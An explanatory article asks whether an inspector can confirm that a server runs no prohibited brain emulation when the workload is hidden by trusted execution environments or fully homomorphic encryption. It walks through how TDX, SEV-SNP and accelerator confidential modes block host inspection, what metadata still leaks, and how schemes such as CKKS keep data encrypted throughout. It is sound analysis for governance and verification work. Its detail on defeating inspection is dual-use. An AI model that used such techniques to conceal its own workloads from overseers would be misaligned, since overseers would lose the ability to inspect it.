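# Confidential computing and homomorphic encryption: can an inspector prove that a server runs no prohibited mind?

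## What the inspector must establish, and how servers are normally inspected

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a program and its data unreadable to the owner of the machine running them. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) seeks the same secrecy through mathematics alone, by letting a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Both have everyday uses. A hospital can train a model on patients' records in a rented data centre without showing them to the centre's staff, and competing companies can analyse their pooled data while each keeps its own share secret. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists AMD, Arm, Intel, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba among the members of an industry consortium that has promoted the hardware approach since 2019.

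The same secrecy would protect someone hiding a crime. Suppose the law forbids running certain digital minds, such as a copy of a person made without their consent, or a copy kept in torment. An inspector at a data centre must establish whether a given server runs one of these prohibited minds. If the customer has encrypted the work, even the company that owns the server may not know.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that a society with digital minds would need inspections of roughly this kind, because someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill such a mind inside a privately owned computer without anyone outside noticing. The paper suggests that the inspector could itself be a digital mind, with open source code and full access to the machine. It would report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. This would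 protect the privacy of the innocent, but it assumes that the inspector can get full access, and the paper adds that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

### The state of brain emulation in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the prohibition is an assumption about a future law. The techniques for hiding a workload already exist, and cloud companies sell some of them.

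An emulation, or upload, is a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, separate this from a simulation, which only matches outward results. They describe a system by its state *x*, a rule *f* that produces the next state from the present state and the input, and a rule *g* that turns the state into output:

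*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its update rule is also *f*, allowing for a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but when asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. An inspector who only reads the messages leaving a server could easily confuse the two, and so needs to see the program's internal state.

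So far, real progress has been on small animals. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. Models built on it reproduce some basic behaviours, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have still not emulated the worm's brain activity, and concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a blog post by the company Nexithon Technologies, the model has no rules for changing its connections and so cannot form a memory. Researchers have since mapped the entire brain and central nervous system of an adult male fly, which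 contain more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to single connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count roughly 16,000 neurons in it, of which people have fully checked 104. Researchers have run "human-scale" brain models, one of them on 14,000 graphics processors, but these cannot be copies of any person because no complete human wiring diagram exists. The McGovern Institute gives 10 to 15 years for a full map of the mouse brain, and the Allen Institute expects a human emulation in perhaps a few decades. Progress could be faster than these forecasts, since better microscopes and AI tracing have already cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the original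 worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

### Five parties and what each can see

The host is whoever owns or operates the physical machine, and the tenant is whoever's program runs on it. The other three parties are the developer who wrote the program, the maker of the chip, and the inspector, who trusts neither the host nor the tenant. On an ordinary server, with no special protection, some of these parties can see much more than others.

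| Party | What it can see on an ordinary server |
|---|---|
| Host | All the contents of memory, the volume and destination of network traffic, power use and running time |
| Tenant | Its own program and data, and nothing of other tenants |
| Software developer | The source code, but usually not the data that a tenant feeds to it |
| Chip maker | The chip's design and any secret keys it keeps from manufacture, but not what later runs on the chip |
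| Inspector | What the others hand over, and whatever the inspector can measure independently |

One company may fill several of these roles. A firm that designs its own accelerators, writes its own software and runs it in its own data centre is the chip maker, developer, tenant and host, so no other party at the site has a reason to contradict it.

Sandberg and Bostrom hold that emulating a brain requires a database of low-level facts about that brain and general rules for updating each part from moment to moment, but no understanding of how the whole brain works. The rules could come from a standard neuron simulator of the kind many laboratories use for harmless research. Everything that made the program a particular person would then be in the database, which the developer may never have seen.

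### How a host reads a tenant's memory

A cloud server usually runs several tenants' work at once, each in its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. A program on the host, called the hypervisor, divides the real machine among them. Each virtual machine's operating system works as if it owned a block of memory starting at address zero. The hypervisor keeps a table that translates those addresses into locations in the memory chips, and the processor uses this table whenever the virtual machine reads or writes memory, which keeps tenants out of one another's memory.

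It does not keep the host out, because the hypervisor controls the table and can use it to find and copy any page of a tenant's memory. The hypervisor can also freeze the virtual machine, save the processor's registers, write the entire memory to a file and resume the machine, often without the tenant noticing more than a short pause. Hosts do this routinely to move a virtual machine from one server to another. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* describes the usual design as one in which the tenant's system trusts the hypervisor completely and the hypervisor has full access to the tenant's memory. Accelerators, the specialised chips that would do most of the computing in an emulation, add little protection, since the data a tenant loads into them normally passes through the server's main memory first.

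Encryption has long protected data at rest on a disk and data in transit across a network. A tenant can encrypt a brain scan before uploading it and keep it encrypted in storage, and a host without the key would learn little except the file's size. Data in use is data that a processor is working on. An ordinary processor cannot do useful arithmetic on ordinary ciphertext, so the program has to decrypt the scan into memory before it can update any neurons, and the hypervisor can then read it.

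Ordinary inspection depends on this gap. The inspector obtains a legal order, the host freezes the virtual machine and copies its memory, and an analyst searches the copy. If the machine held an emulation, the analyst could expect to find an enormous table of neurons and connections, a loop that updates it, and probably a smaller program that supplies sights, sounds and bodily sensations. Recognising these might take skill, but the copy would contain them in readable form.

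Even so, the host might copy the wrong virtual machine, or move one running a prohibited mind elsewhere before the inspection. An inspector who does not trust the host would therefore have to arrive unannounced and supervise the copying. The inspector would also need an outside register of permissions, because an authorised emulation and an unauthorised copy of it can be identical bit for bit. Memory might show whose mind is running, but not whether that person consented.

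Both techniques protect data while it is being processed, when it would normally be exposed. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor, keeps the hypervisor out of the tenant's memory, and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets the server compute on data without decrypting it. The host can then no longer answer the inspector's question by looking at the tenant's data, so the inspector has to rely on evidence that the chip can sign.

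### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

That evidence rests on a few standard tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which a public formula computes from the file's entire contents. Anyone can recompute it, and with a good formula nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Under the common formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An inspector who records the hash of a memory copy on the day of the visit can later show that nobody has altered the copy.

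An encryption key is a secret number that locks and unlocks data. A thief who steals an encrypted disk without its key cannot read the data. Many systems use keys in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, and only the private key can unlock data locked with the public key.

Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The signer combines the hash of a document with a private key to produce a signature, and anyone who has the public key can check it. If a developer signs a program and somebody then changes one byte, the check fails. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the document's contents are true.

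The person checking must also know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular owner. A certificate chain is a series of certificates that starts from a key the checker already trusts, with each key used to sign the certificate for the next. For example, a chip maker uses its master key to sign a certificate for one chip's key, and the chip uses that key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. When the chip sends this signed statement to a distant party, it is called a remote attestation. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* describes one way to set this up. At the end of manufacture, the maker burns a random secret into fuses inside the chip, collects the matching public key and issues a certificate for it.

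### How much computing an emulation needs

An inspector also wants to know how large a machine to worry about. An example site might have 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for a total of 10^19. The figure per chip is a realistic peak, though real programs run slower. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus cluster, which has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 10^15 per chip.

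Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. The last column applies their estimates to the example site.

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Operations a second | What 10^19 would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections | 10^18 | Ten emulations in real time |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical state of 10^15 small compartments of neurons | 10^22 | One, at a thousandth of real time |
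| Metabolome | About 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 | One, at a millionth of real time |

These numbers are rough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that the spiking figure does not fit the method used for the rest of the table. Multiplying 10^15 connections by 10 operations and 1,000 time steps a second gives 10^19, and one emulation would then use the whole site. With 10^14 connections the product would be 10^18, and the McGovern Institute's "more than 100 trillion" connections is compatible with either count. Nobody knows which row is right, either. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, experts tended to place the necessary detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement "radically uncertain".

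Carlsmith's own estimate is much lower. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second, the output of a single accelerator at the example site, is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His definition of matching the brain's task performance leaves out consciousness, moral status and continuity with a particular person. A program of that size might do someone's job without copying anyone, so his figure cannot be used as an estimate of the computing power an emulation needs.

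Memory could be the limiting factor before speed is. Sandberg and Bostrom put the storage for a spiking network at 8,000 terabytes. Large current accelerators hold up to 288 gigabytes each, so 10,000 of them hold about 2,900 terabytes, roughly a third of what one emulation needs on that estimate. The host would have to add ordinary server memory or compress the data, and moving data between chips would slow the emulation. The counts in the table are therefore best read as upper limits for each level of detail.

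A site too slow to run an emulation in real time could still break the law. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original brain, and Bostrom and Shulman treat subjective time as proportional to the speed of computation. At the electrophysiology level, the example site could give one emulated person about 86 seconds of experience a day, and the law would forbid those seconds if they were torment. At the spiking level, a real-time emulation would need 1,000 accelerators by the roadmap's figure, which is a tenth of the site, and from outside it might look like a large customer's ordinary workload.

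## Trying to read a workload inside a trusted execution environment

Suppose the inspector visits the example site and asks about a tenant who rents 1,000 of its 10,000 accelerators, enough by the roadmap's figure to run one emulation in real time. The host cooperates, giving the inspector administrator rights on every server, full control of the hypervisor and permission to open any cabinet. On ordinary servers, that would be enough to copy the tenant's memory, but this tenant rents confidential virtual machines, each of which runs entirely inside a TEE.

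As on an ordinary server, the processor has to decrypt data before it can calculate. If the tenant is running an emulation, the state of its neurons therefore exists in readable form, but only inside the site's chips, and the hardware blocks the routes a host would normally use to reach it.

### Where each attempt to read memory stops

The inspector uses the hypervisor's table to find the physical location of one of the tenant's pages, then tries to read the page. On a server that uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the attempt fails at the memory controller, the part of the processor that handles all traffic to the memory chips. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the mechanism. The processor moves data in small blocks called cache lines, and each line carries an "owner bit". The controller sets this bit to 1 when it writes data under a key reserved for confidential virtual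 machines, and clears it on any other write. If the bit is 1, the controller releases the line's contents only to code running in a special processor mode called SEAM.

The confidential virtual machines and the TDX module, a small Intel program that manages them, run in that mode. The hypervisor runs outside it, regardless of its administrator's rights. The processor loads only a version of the module that Intel has signed, so the inspector cannot replace it with an unsigned one that would help the inspection.

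Next, the inspector freezes the virtual machine and copies all its memory, as in an ordinary inspection. Some designs allow the copying, but the copy is useless because the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the keys sit in protected hardware registers that no software can read, however privileged. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines, TDX also gives each virtual machine its own key. If the inspector loaded the encrypted pages into another machine, it would therefore decrypt them with the wrong key and produce noise.

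Guessing the key would take far too long. AES, the standard cipher for this kind of work, uses keys of at least 128 bits, so there are at least 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. If the entire example site could test one key per operation, at 10^19 operations a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about a trillion years.

Freezing a virtual machine also used to expose the processor's registers, which hold the few numbers a program is working on at that instant. An inspector who froze the machine repeatedly could have collected a stream of these numbers. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* describes how AMD closed this gap. AMD's first design, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypted only memory. The second, SEV-ES, also encrypted the registers each time control passed to the hypervisor.

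The hypervisor still controlled the address table. A hostile host could save an encrypted page and restore it later without decrypting it. If the page held a count of failed password attempts, restoring it would reset the count and allow unlimited guesses. AMD's third version, SEV-SNP, prevents the hypervisor from tampering with the mappings in this way. An inspector can no longer use the table to read the tenant's memory or to trick the tenant's software into revealing it.

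The inspector could also try to attach a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its variables. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic for running AI models confidentially, lists breakpoints, traces and counters among the features that a TEE disables. Logging in to the virtual machine requires the tenant's credentials. The virtual machine's own administrator can read and change everything in it, so a court order against the tenant might succeed where one against the host fails, if the inspector can identify the tenant and the court can reach them.

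An inspector could also try to break in. The hypervisor supplies the virtual machine's disks, network connections and other devices, and a malformed reply from one of these might trigger a bug in the tenant's operating system. Programmers now defend against this. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, explain that Linux developers traditionally worried about hostile user programs and a limited set of outside attackers, and that confidential computing adds new lines of attack. Intel's security specification for Linux therefore treats the hypervisor as untrusted. The tenant's software cannot distinguish a lawful inspector with the host's rights from a criminal who has stolen them.

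If allowed to open the cabinets, the inspector could connect a probe to the wires between the processor and its memory. The probe would record ciphertext, although researchers have recovered some data this way. Intel (2025) says its protection does not cover this kind of physical attack.

The host can still stop the tenant's work by shutting down the confidential virtual machine, as it could any other. But cutting the power also erases the memory key, so an inspector who ordered a shutdown would be left with an encrypted copy that nobody could ever read. If the machine had been running a person, the inspector would have stopped them without learning who they were.

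### One program, a whole virtual machine, or an accelerator

The main designs differ in how much of a workload they can hide.

| Design | What it protects | What it could hide of an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The encryption keys or a small control program |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The simulator, its operating system and the data in main memory |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The same as TDX |
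| Nvidia confidential mode | Data and calculations on an accelerator | The updating of neurons, which is most of the computing |

Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the oldest of these Intel and AMD designs, creates a protected region called an enclave inside an ordinary program. The processor blocks the operating system and the hypervisor from the enclave and encrypts the enclave's data before it goes to memory. A developer has to decide which code belongs inside and adapt it to run there. Early versions also offered little memory. An enclave suits a program that guards passwords or handles card payments, but it would be poorly suited to a simulation of 10^11 neurons.

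TDX and SEV-SNP isolate a complete virtual machine, so the tenant can keep using existing software. According to Intel's product support page, activating TDX requires no change to an application's code in most cases. A tenant could therefore load a brain into an unmodified standard neuron simulator and hide both without special skill in security.

Intel has now settled on this approach, announcing on 9 October 2026 that it would retire SGX and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Diamond Rapids, an upcoming generation of server processors, will be the last to include SGX, and that Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) presents the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.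 Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, IBM, Alibaba and Volcano among the clouds that already offer TDX.

The market is moving from enclaves to confidential virtual machines, which hide more software at once and so leave an inspector more to examine, even when the tenant agrees to reveal it. An enclave can be small enough for an expert to review line by line, but a confidential virtual machine contains an operating system, many background services and the tenant's application, any of which could affect what the machine does. Antipov notes that organisations that used SGX to check particular software components will have to rethink their designs.

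Some commercial systems sold for confidential work still depend on the host's own software. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* describes designs in which the hypervisor isolates the protected region, and places Amazon's Nitro Enclaves close to this type. Amazon designed its system to prevent its own staff from reaching customers' data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that a third party has verified this. But the barrier includes software that Amazon writes, so a cooperative host like Amazon might be able to build a version that gave an inspector access to future workloads. The host of a TDX or SEV-SNP server could not do this without the chip maker's help.

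### Extending the protection to accelerators

A TEE in the main processor does not automatically protect the processing units and memory of the tenant's accelerators. On older systems, an inspector could have read data as it crossed the connection between the main processor and an accelerator, or used the accelerator's debugging tools to copy its memory.

Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that closes both routes. The main processor and the accelerator set up an encrypted channel, so that anyone watching the connection between them records only ciphertext. The data then passes through several steps:

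1. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the tenant's data inside the main processor.
2. It encrypts the data again with a key that it shares with the accelerator.
3. The data crosses the connection in encrypted form.
4. The accelerator decrypts it into private memory and does the arithmetic.
5. The accelerator encrypts the result before sending it back.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant in which only the accelerator holds the key. The main processor then passes along data it cannot read, and its software needs no TEE. In either case, the accelerator turns off its debugging and measuring features while it works. Intel is building support for such arrangements into its chips. AnandP's *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* introduces a feature that encrypts traffic between a confidential virtual machine and devices such as accelerators, network cards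 and storage drives.

A probe would be harder to attach to an accelerator's memory than to a server's, because many accelerators have their memory sealed into the same package as the processor, with no exposed wires between them. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* observes that this physical protection makes encrypting the memory less important. A host can also assign each accelerator to one tenant at a time, which removes the risk of another tenant spying on it.

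An inspector has more ways to try to read a workload on an accelerator that lacks a confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a designer can extend a TEE in the main processor to include such an accelerator. The accelerator would then hold the tenant's data without any encryption or isolation of its own, so the data's secrecy would depend entirely on how well the attachment blocked the host's access.

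The links between accelerators may be another weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device, and their design does not cover the security of high-speed links between several of them. An emulation spread over 1,000 accelerators would constantly send signals from neurons on one chip to neurons on another. If any link were unencrypted, a host cooperating with the inspector could record the traffic, and the inspector might learn a good deal from it. A careful tenant would therefore choose hardware that encrypts the links, or encrypt the messages in software and accept the delay.

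The main drawback of this protection is that it slows programs down. An accelerator does its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, so most of the added work is in moving data in and out. A program that loads its data once and then calculates for hours should slow down less than one that exchanges data all the time. Memory encryption alone adds little overhead. Microsoft has used it in its game consoles since the Xbox 360, and games are among the most demanding programs people run. Protecting a large memory against someone who physically alters or replays its contents adds more overhead.

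### What the host can still measure

The host still assigns memory, schedules work and supplies electricity, and each of these tasks gives it information. The table applies this to the tenant with 1,000 accelerators.

| Measurement | How the host obtains it | What it might show here |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size | The hypervisor assigns the memory | Up to 288 terabytes on the accelerators, plus the servers' memory |
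| Running time | The host starts, stops and bills the machines | Whether they run for an hour or for months without a break |
| Access patterns | The hypervisor handles requests for missing pages | Which pages of server memory the program uses, and when |
| Network volume | All traffic passes through the host's equipment | The amount, timing and destination of encrypted messages |
| Power | The host reads its electricity meters | About 700 kilowatts, if each accelerator draws 700 watts |

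When a program tries to access a page that is not in memory, the processor interrupts it and gives the hypervisor the page's address so that the hypervisor can supply the page. A host can deliberately remove pages and record the order in which the program tries to access them. This reveals the program's access pattern, but not the contents of the pages. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* warns that even the addresses may reveal too much, and describes a protective layer inside the TEE that could limit how often such interruptions happen.

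These measurements can sometimes rule out an emulation. The roadmap estimates that a spiking network would need 8,000 terabytes. The tenant's accelerators could hold less than 4% of that, so the tenant would need about 7,700 terabytes of other memory, which the host could hardly overlook. If a workload is large enough to be an emulation, the measurements cannot identify what it contains.

Tenants can also make the measurements less useful. Some confidential AI services pass users' messages through relays and disguise the metadata that shows who sent what and when. Gloria Z explains that this stops an operator from singling out a particular person and sending their request to a compromised machine, because the operator cannot tell one user's request from another's. The same methods would make it harder for an inspector to connect a workload with the person behind it.

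### Confidential computing as an ordinary service

A tenant who rents this protection need not attract suspicion. Gloria Z describes private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, that are already in production and follow a similar pattern. The user's phone or computer contacts the service, checks signed evidence of the software in the TEE and sets up an encrypted channel that ends inside it. The company carries messages to and from the TEE but cannot read them. This is a selling point, because users do not have to rely on the company's promise of good behaviour.

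Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply the same idea to a service with three parties that distrust one another. The owner of an AI model wants to hide its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The user wants to hide questions and answers, and the cloud company wants to assure both that it cannot see their data. An emulation would fit this arrangement with few changes, with the brain's database in place of the weights and its sensory input in place of the user's questions.

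Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for model weights. It strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant to withstand state-sponsored thieves. For the most dangerous models, which need those levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a company may want to keep the weights inside TEEs from the start of training, so that even the company that owns them has no direct access. A tenant who protected a brain in this way could not simply hand its contents to an inspector. From outside, the inspector might not be able to tell a tenant hiding a prohibited mind from a company securing a dangerous AI model.

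Governments are encouraging the technology too. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, shows how to run an encrypted AI model on sample health data in a rented confidential virtual machine. A separate service releases the key to decrypt the model only after the machine has proved which protections are active. The draft recommends this to finance, healthcare and government as a way to make their data "opaque to the cloud provider". If hospitals and banks follow that recommendation, an inspector who treats every opaque workload as suspect would have to investigate them too.

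Some customers want protection from legal orders as well as from thieves. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* lists fear of subpoenas among the reasons tenants may distrust a cloud company. If a tenant uses a confidential virtual machine, a host under subpoena can hand over the encrypted memory, the electricity records and the tenant's bills, but not the unencrypted data.

A company that runs its own workload on its own machines chose the program and may hold the keys to its data. But a host that only rents out machines doesn't know what its tenant is running, so it can't tell an inspector, even if it hands over every password it has and opens every cabinet on the site.

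## Trying to read a homomorphically encrypted workload

Unlike a TEE, which leaves readable data inside the site's chips, FHE leaves none anywhere on the site. Even the server's results are ciphertext, which only the tenant's key can decrypt. An inspector who controlled every processor, registers included, would see only encrypted numbers. FHE also runs on ordinary chips, so a court would gain nothing by ordering the chip maker to help.

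### Adding and multiplying encrypted bits

A scheme that van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published in 2010 shows how this works with nothing more than whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, the tenant picks two random whole numbers, *q* and a much smaller *r*, and computes

*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*

To decrypt, the tenant divides *c* by *p* and looks at the remainder, 2*r* + *m*. An even remainder means 0 and an odd one means 1. With *p* = 101, two encryptions might look like this:

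| Bit | *q* | *r* | Ciphertext | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 712 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 507 | 2 |

The server receives 712 and 507 but not 101. It adds the two ciphertexts and gets 1,219. The tenant divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 7. This is odd, so the answer is 1, which is correct because 1 + 0 = 1. The server can also multiply them to get 360,984. Dividing this by 101 leaves the tenant with a remainder of 10. This is even, so the answer is 0, which matches 1 × 0 = 0.

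Adding two bits modulo 2 gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and multiplying them gives 1 only when both are. Engineers can build any digital circuit from these two operations and a constant 1, so in principle a server could run a whole emulation on encrypted bits.

The term 2*r*, called the noise, keeps the key secret. Without it, two encrypted zeros would be exact multiples of the key, such as 707 and 505, and anyone could use Euclid's algorithm to find their greatest common divisor, which is the key, 101. Choosing *q* and *r* at random also gives the same bit a different ciphertext each time, so the host cannot compile a list of which ciphertexts mean 1. With *q* = 9 and *r* = 3, for example, a 1 becomes 916. An inspector could guess a key as small as 101, but real schemes use keys far too long to guess.

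### Why the noise grows, and how bootstrapping removes it

Each operation increases the remainder. Adding two ciphertexts adds their remainders, and multiplying them multiplies their remainders. If the server multiplies 712 by itself, the remainder is 25, which correctly decrypts to 1. If it multiplies by 712 once more, the remainder should be 125, but that exceeds the key, 101. Dividing by the key therefore leaves 24, which is even, so the tenant reads 1 × 1 × 1 as 0.

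A longer key only postpones the failure. With a key of 100 digits, the server could multiply together about 140 ciphertexts like 712 before the answer became unreliable. Each update of an emulation's neurons depends on the one before, so an emulation that updates them 1,000 times a second would pass that limit in well under a second of experience.

Craig Gentry found a way round this in 2009, called bootstrapping. Decryption removes noise, but the server must not decrypt anything, so Gentry had it carry out the decryption under a further layer of encryption:

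1. The tenant encrypts the bits of the secret key and gives these ciphertexts to the server.
2. When the noise in a result nears the limit, the server takes that ciphertext's own digits as the input to a new calculation.
3. It works through the decryption procedure as a circuit of additions and multiplications, using the encrypted key bits.
4. The output is a new encryption of the same bit. Its noise comes only from the circuit the server has just run.

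This works only if the decryption circuit is short enough to run, along with at least one more useful operation, before the noise grows too large. Division by a long number takes too many steps, so the 2010 scheme simplifies decryption first. Once a scheme meets this condition, the server can keep calculating indefinitely.

An inspector who searches the site will therefore find a copy of the secret key, but it will be encrypted, usually under that same key. Cryptographers assume that giving a server such a copy is safe, although nobody has proved this for the schemes in common use.

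### Learning with errors and the CKKS scheme

Modern schemes replace the whole numbers with a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, describes it as a noisy version of linear algebra. A secret list of numbers **s** and a public table **A** produce

**y** = **As** + **e** (mod *q*)

where **e** is a list of small random errors and "mod *q*" means that the arithmetic wraps round at *q*, as hours wrap round at 12. The task is to find **s** from **A** and **y**.

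Suppose the secret is (3, 5), *q* is 17, and the equations are 4*a* + 7*b* = 13 and 2*a* + 9*b* = 0. School algebra recovers *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. If errors of one change the right-hand sides to 14 and 16, the same algebra gives the wrong answer, *a* = 13 and *b* = 14. An attacker could still try every possible secret when there are only two unknowns, but no known method is fast enough when there are many hundreds or thousands.

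The CKKS scheme, named after its four inventors, builds on a version of this problem that uses polynomials. It suits neural simulation because it works on approximate decimal numbers, such as voltages, where the 2010 scheme handles single bits. Kun (2026), in *CKKS*, sets out the form of a ciphertext. It is a pair of polynomials, *c*₀ and *c*₁, with *c*₁ chosen at random and

*c*₀ = −*c*₁*s* + *m* + *e*

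Here *s* is the secret key, *m* the message and *e* a small error. The key holder computes *c*₀ + *c*₁*s*, which cancels the random part and leaves *m* + *e*. Before encrypting, the tenant multiplies each number by a large scale so that the error has little effect. At a scale of 1,000, a neuron's voltage of −65.2 millivolts becomes −65,200. If the error is 3, decryption gives −65,197, and dividing by the scale gives −65.197.

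Multiplying two ciphertexts also multiplies their scales. The server divides the result to bring the scale back down, and each division uses up part of the range of numbers the ciphertext can hold. Bootstrapping restores that range. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) calls bootstrapping the slowest part of homomorphic encryption.

CKKS can pack tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and process them together, but it loses a little accuracy. In one of Kun's demonstrations, a small fraud detector lost about two bits of precision in a single run. An emulation would feed each result into the next update, so these errors could build up over months. Real neurons are noisy too, and nobody knows how much extra error an emulated person could tolerate.

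### What the server still knows about the program

FHE hides the data but leaves the program visible, because the server needs instructions for whether to add or multiply and which ciphertexts to use. If the tenant ran a standard neuron simulator on an encrypted brain, the host would see the simulator's circuit, with the same update repeated for about 10^11 neurons at every time step.

The inspector could check the host's account of that circuit. Most FHE calculations give the same output when repeated on the same input, and repeating them requires only the evaluation keys, which the tenant gives the server for multiplication and bootstrapping. The inspector could copy some ciphertexts before and after a step, redo the step on a separate machine and compare the results.

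Recognising the simulator would give the inspector a specific reason to question the tenant, which the electricity bill of a confidential virtual machine would not. It would not prove a crime, because the encrypted data might describe an authorised emulation, an artificial network or random numbers.

The wiring might reveal more. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, and a simulator saves work by following a list of these connections. If the tenant left that list unencrypted, the host could see which neuron feeds which, and the inspector might be able to match the pattern to a registered brain scan. The tenant could hide the wiring by treating every pair of neurons as possibly connected, but the simulator would then have to process 10^22 pairs instead of 10^15 connections, ten million times as many.

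A universal circuit hides the program at a lower price. It is a fixed circuit that can imitate any other circuit up to a certain size, and it takes a description of that circuit as part of its input. The tenant encrypts the description along with the data, so the host sees the same operations whether the program is an emulation or a weather forecast. Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 that a universal circuit for programs of *n* operations needs a number of operations proportional to *n* log *n*. For 10^15 operations the logarithm is about 50, so hiding the program would multiply the cost by at least 50 or so. The inspector would then learn only the maximum size of the program. (Program obfuscation is a different technique, which Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation*, describes as hiding the code rather than the data.)

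Homomorphic encryption also removes one kind of evidence that a TEE leaves behind. An ordinary program can skip silent neurons, and the host can infer something about the brain's activity from the pattern of skipped work. A server that cannot read the data cannot identify the silent neurons, so it has to update them all, which wastes a great deal of computation. The host's timing and page records are then the same whether the emulated person is asleep or in distress.

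### The speed of encrypted AI in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Belfort released Bel-0, which it describes as the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports that Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. It produces about two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. A year earlier, researchers were still working with far smaller models, such as GPT-2 from 2019, which *EncryptedLLM* (2025) ran under FHE on graphics processors.

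Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens a second and lists other restrictions. The preview serves one user at a time, and a prompt and its answer cannot exceed 513 tokens combined. Each token passes through 32 layers of encrypted calculation, each of which needs its own bootstrapping.

The preview also shows that what an inspector can read depends on who holds the key. All users of the public preview share one secret key, although De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key to read an answer. Belfort has published the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates the key. Anyone, including an inspector, can therefore recreate the key and decrypt any ciphertext from the preview, so it makes little difference whether Belfort also keeps a copy on its server. Belfort says the preview is suitable only for test data. It chose a shared key for simplicity,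 because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for each secret key. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and an inspector could read nothing on that version.

De Poorter says that Bel-0 is much slower than the same model without encryption but gives no figure for the same chips, so what follows is a rough estimate. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^10 for this one. Without encryption, eight chips at 10^15 operations a second could produce 500,000 tokens a second in theory, and perhaps 100,000 in practice when serving many users at once. Bel-0 produces 1.7 tokens a second, so encryption reduces output by a factor of roughly 60,000.

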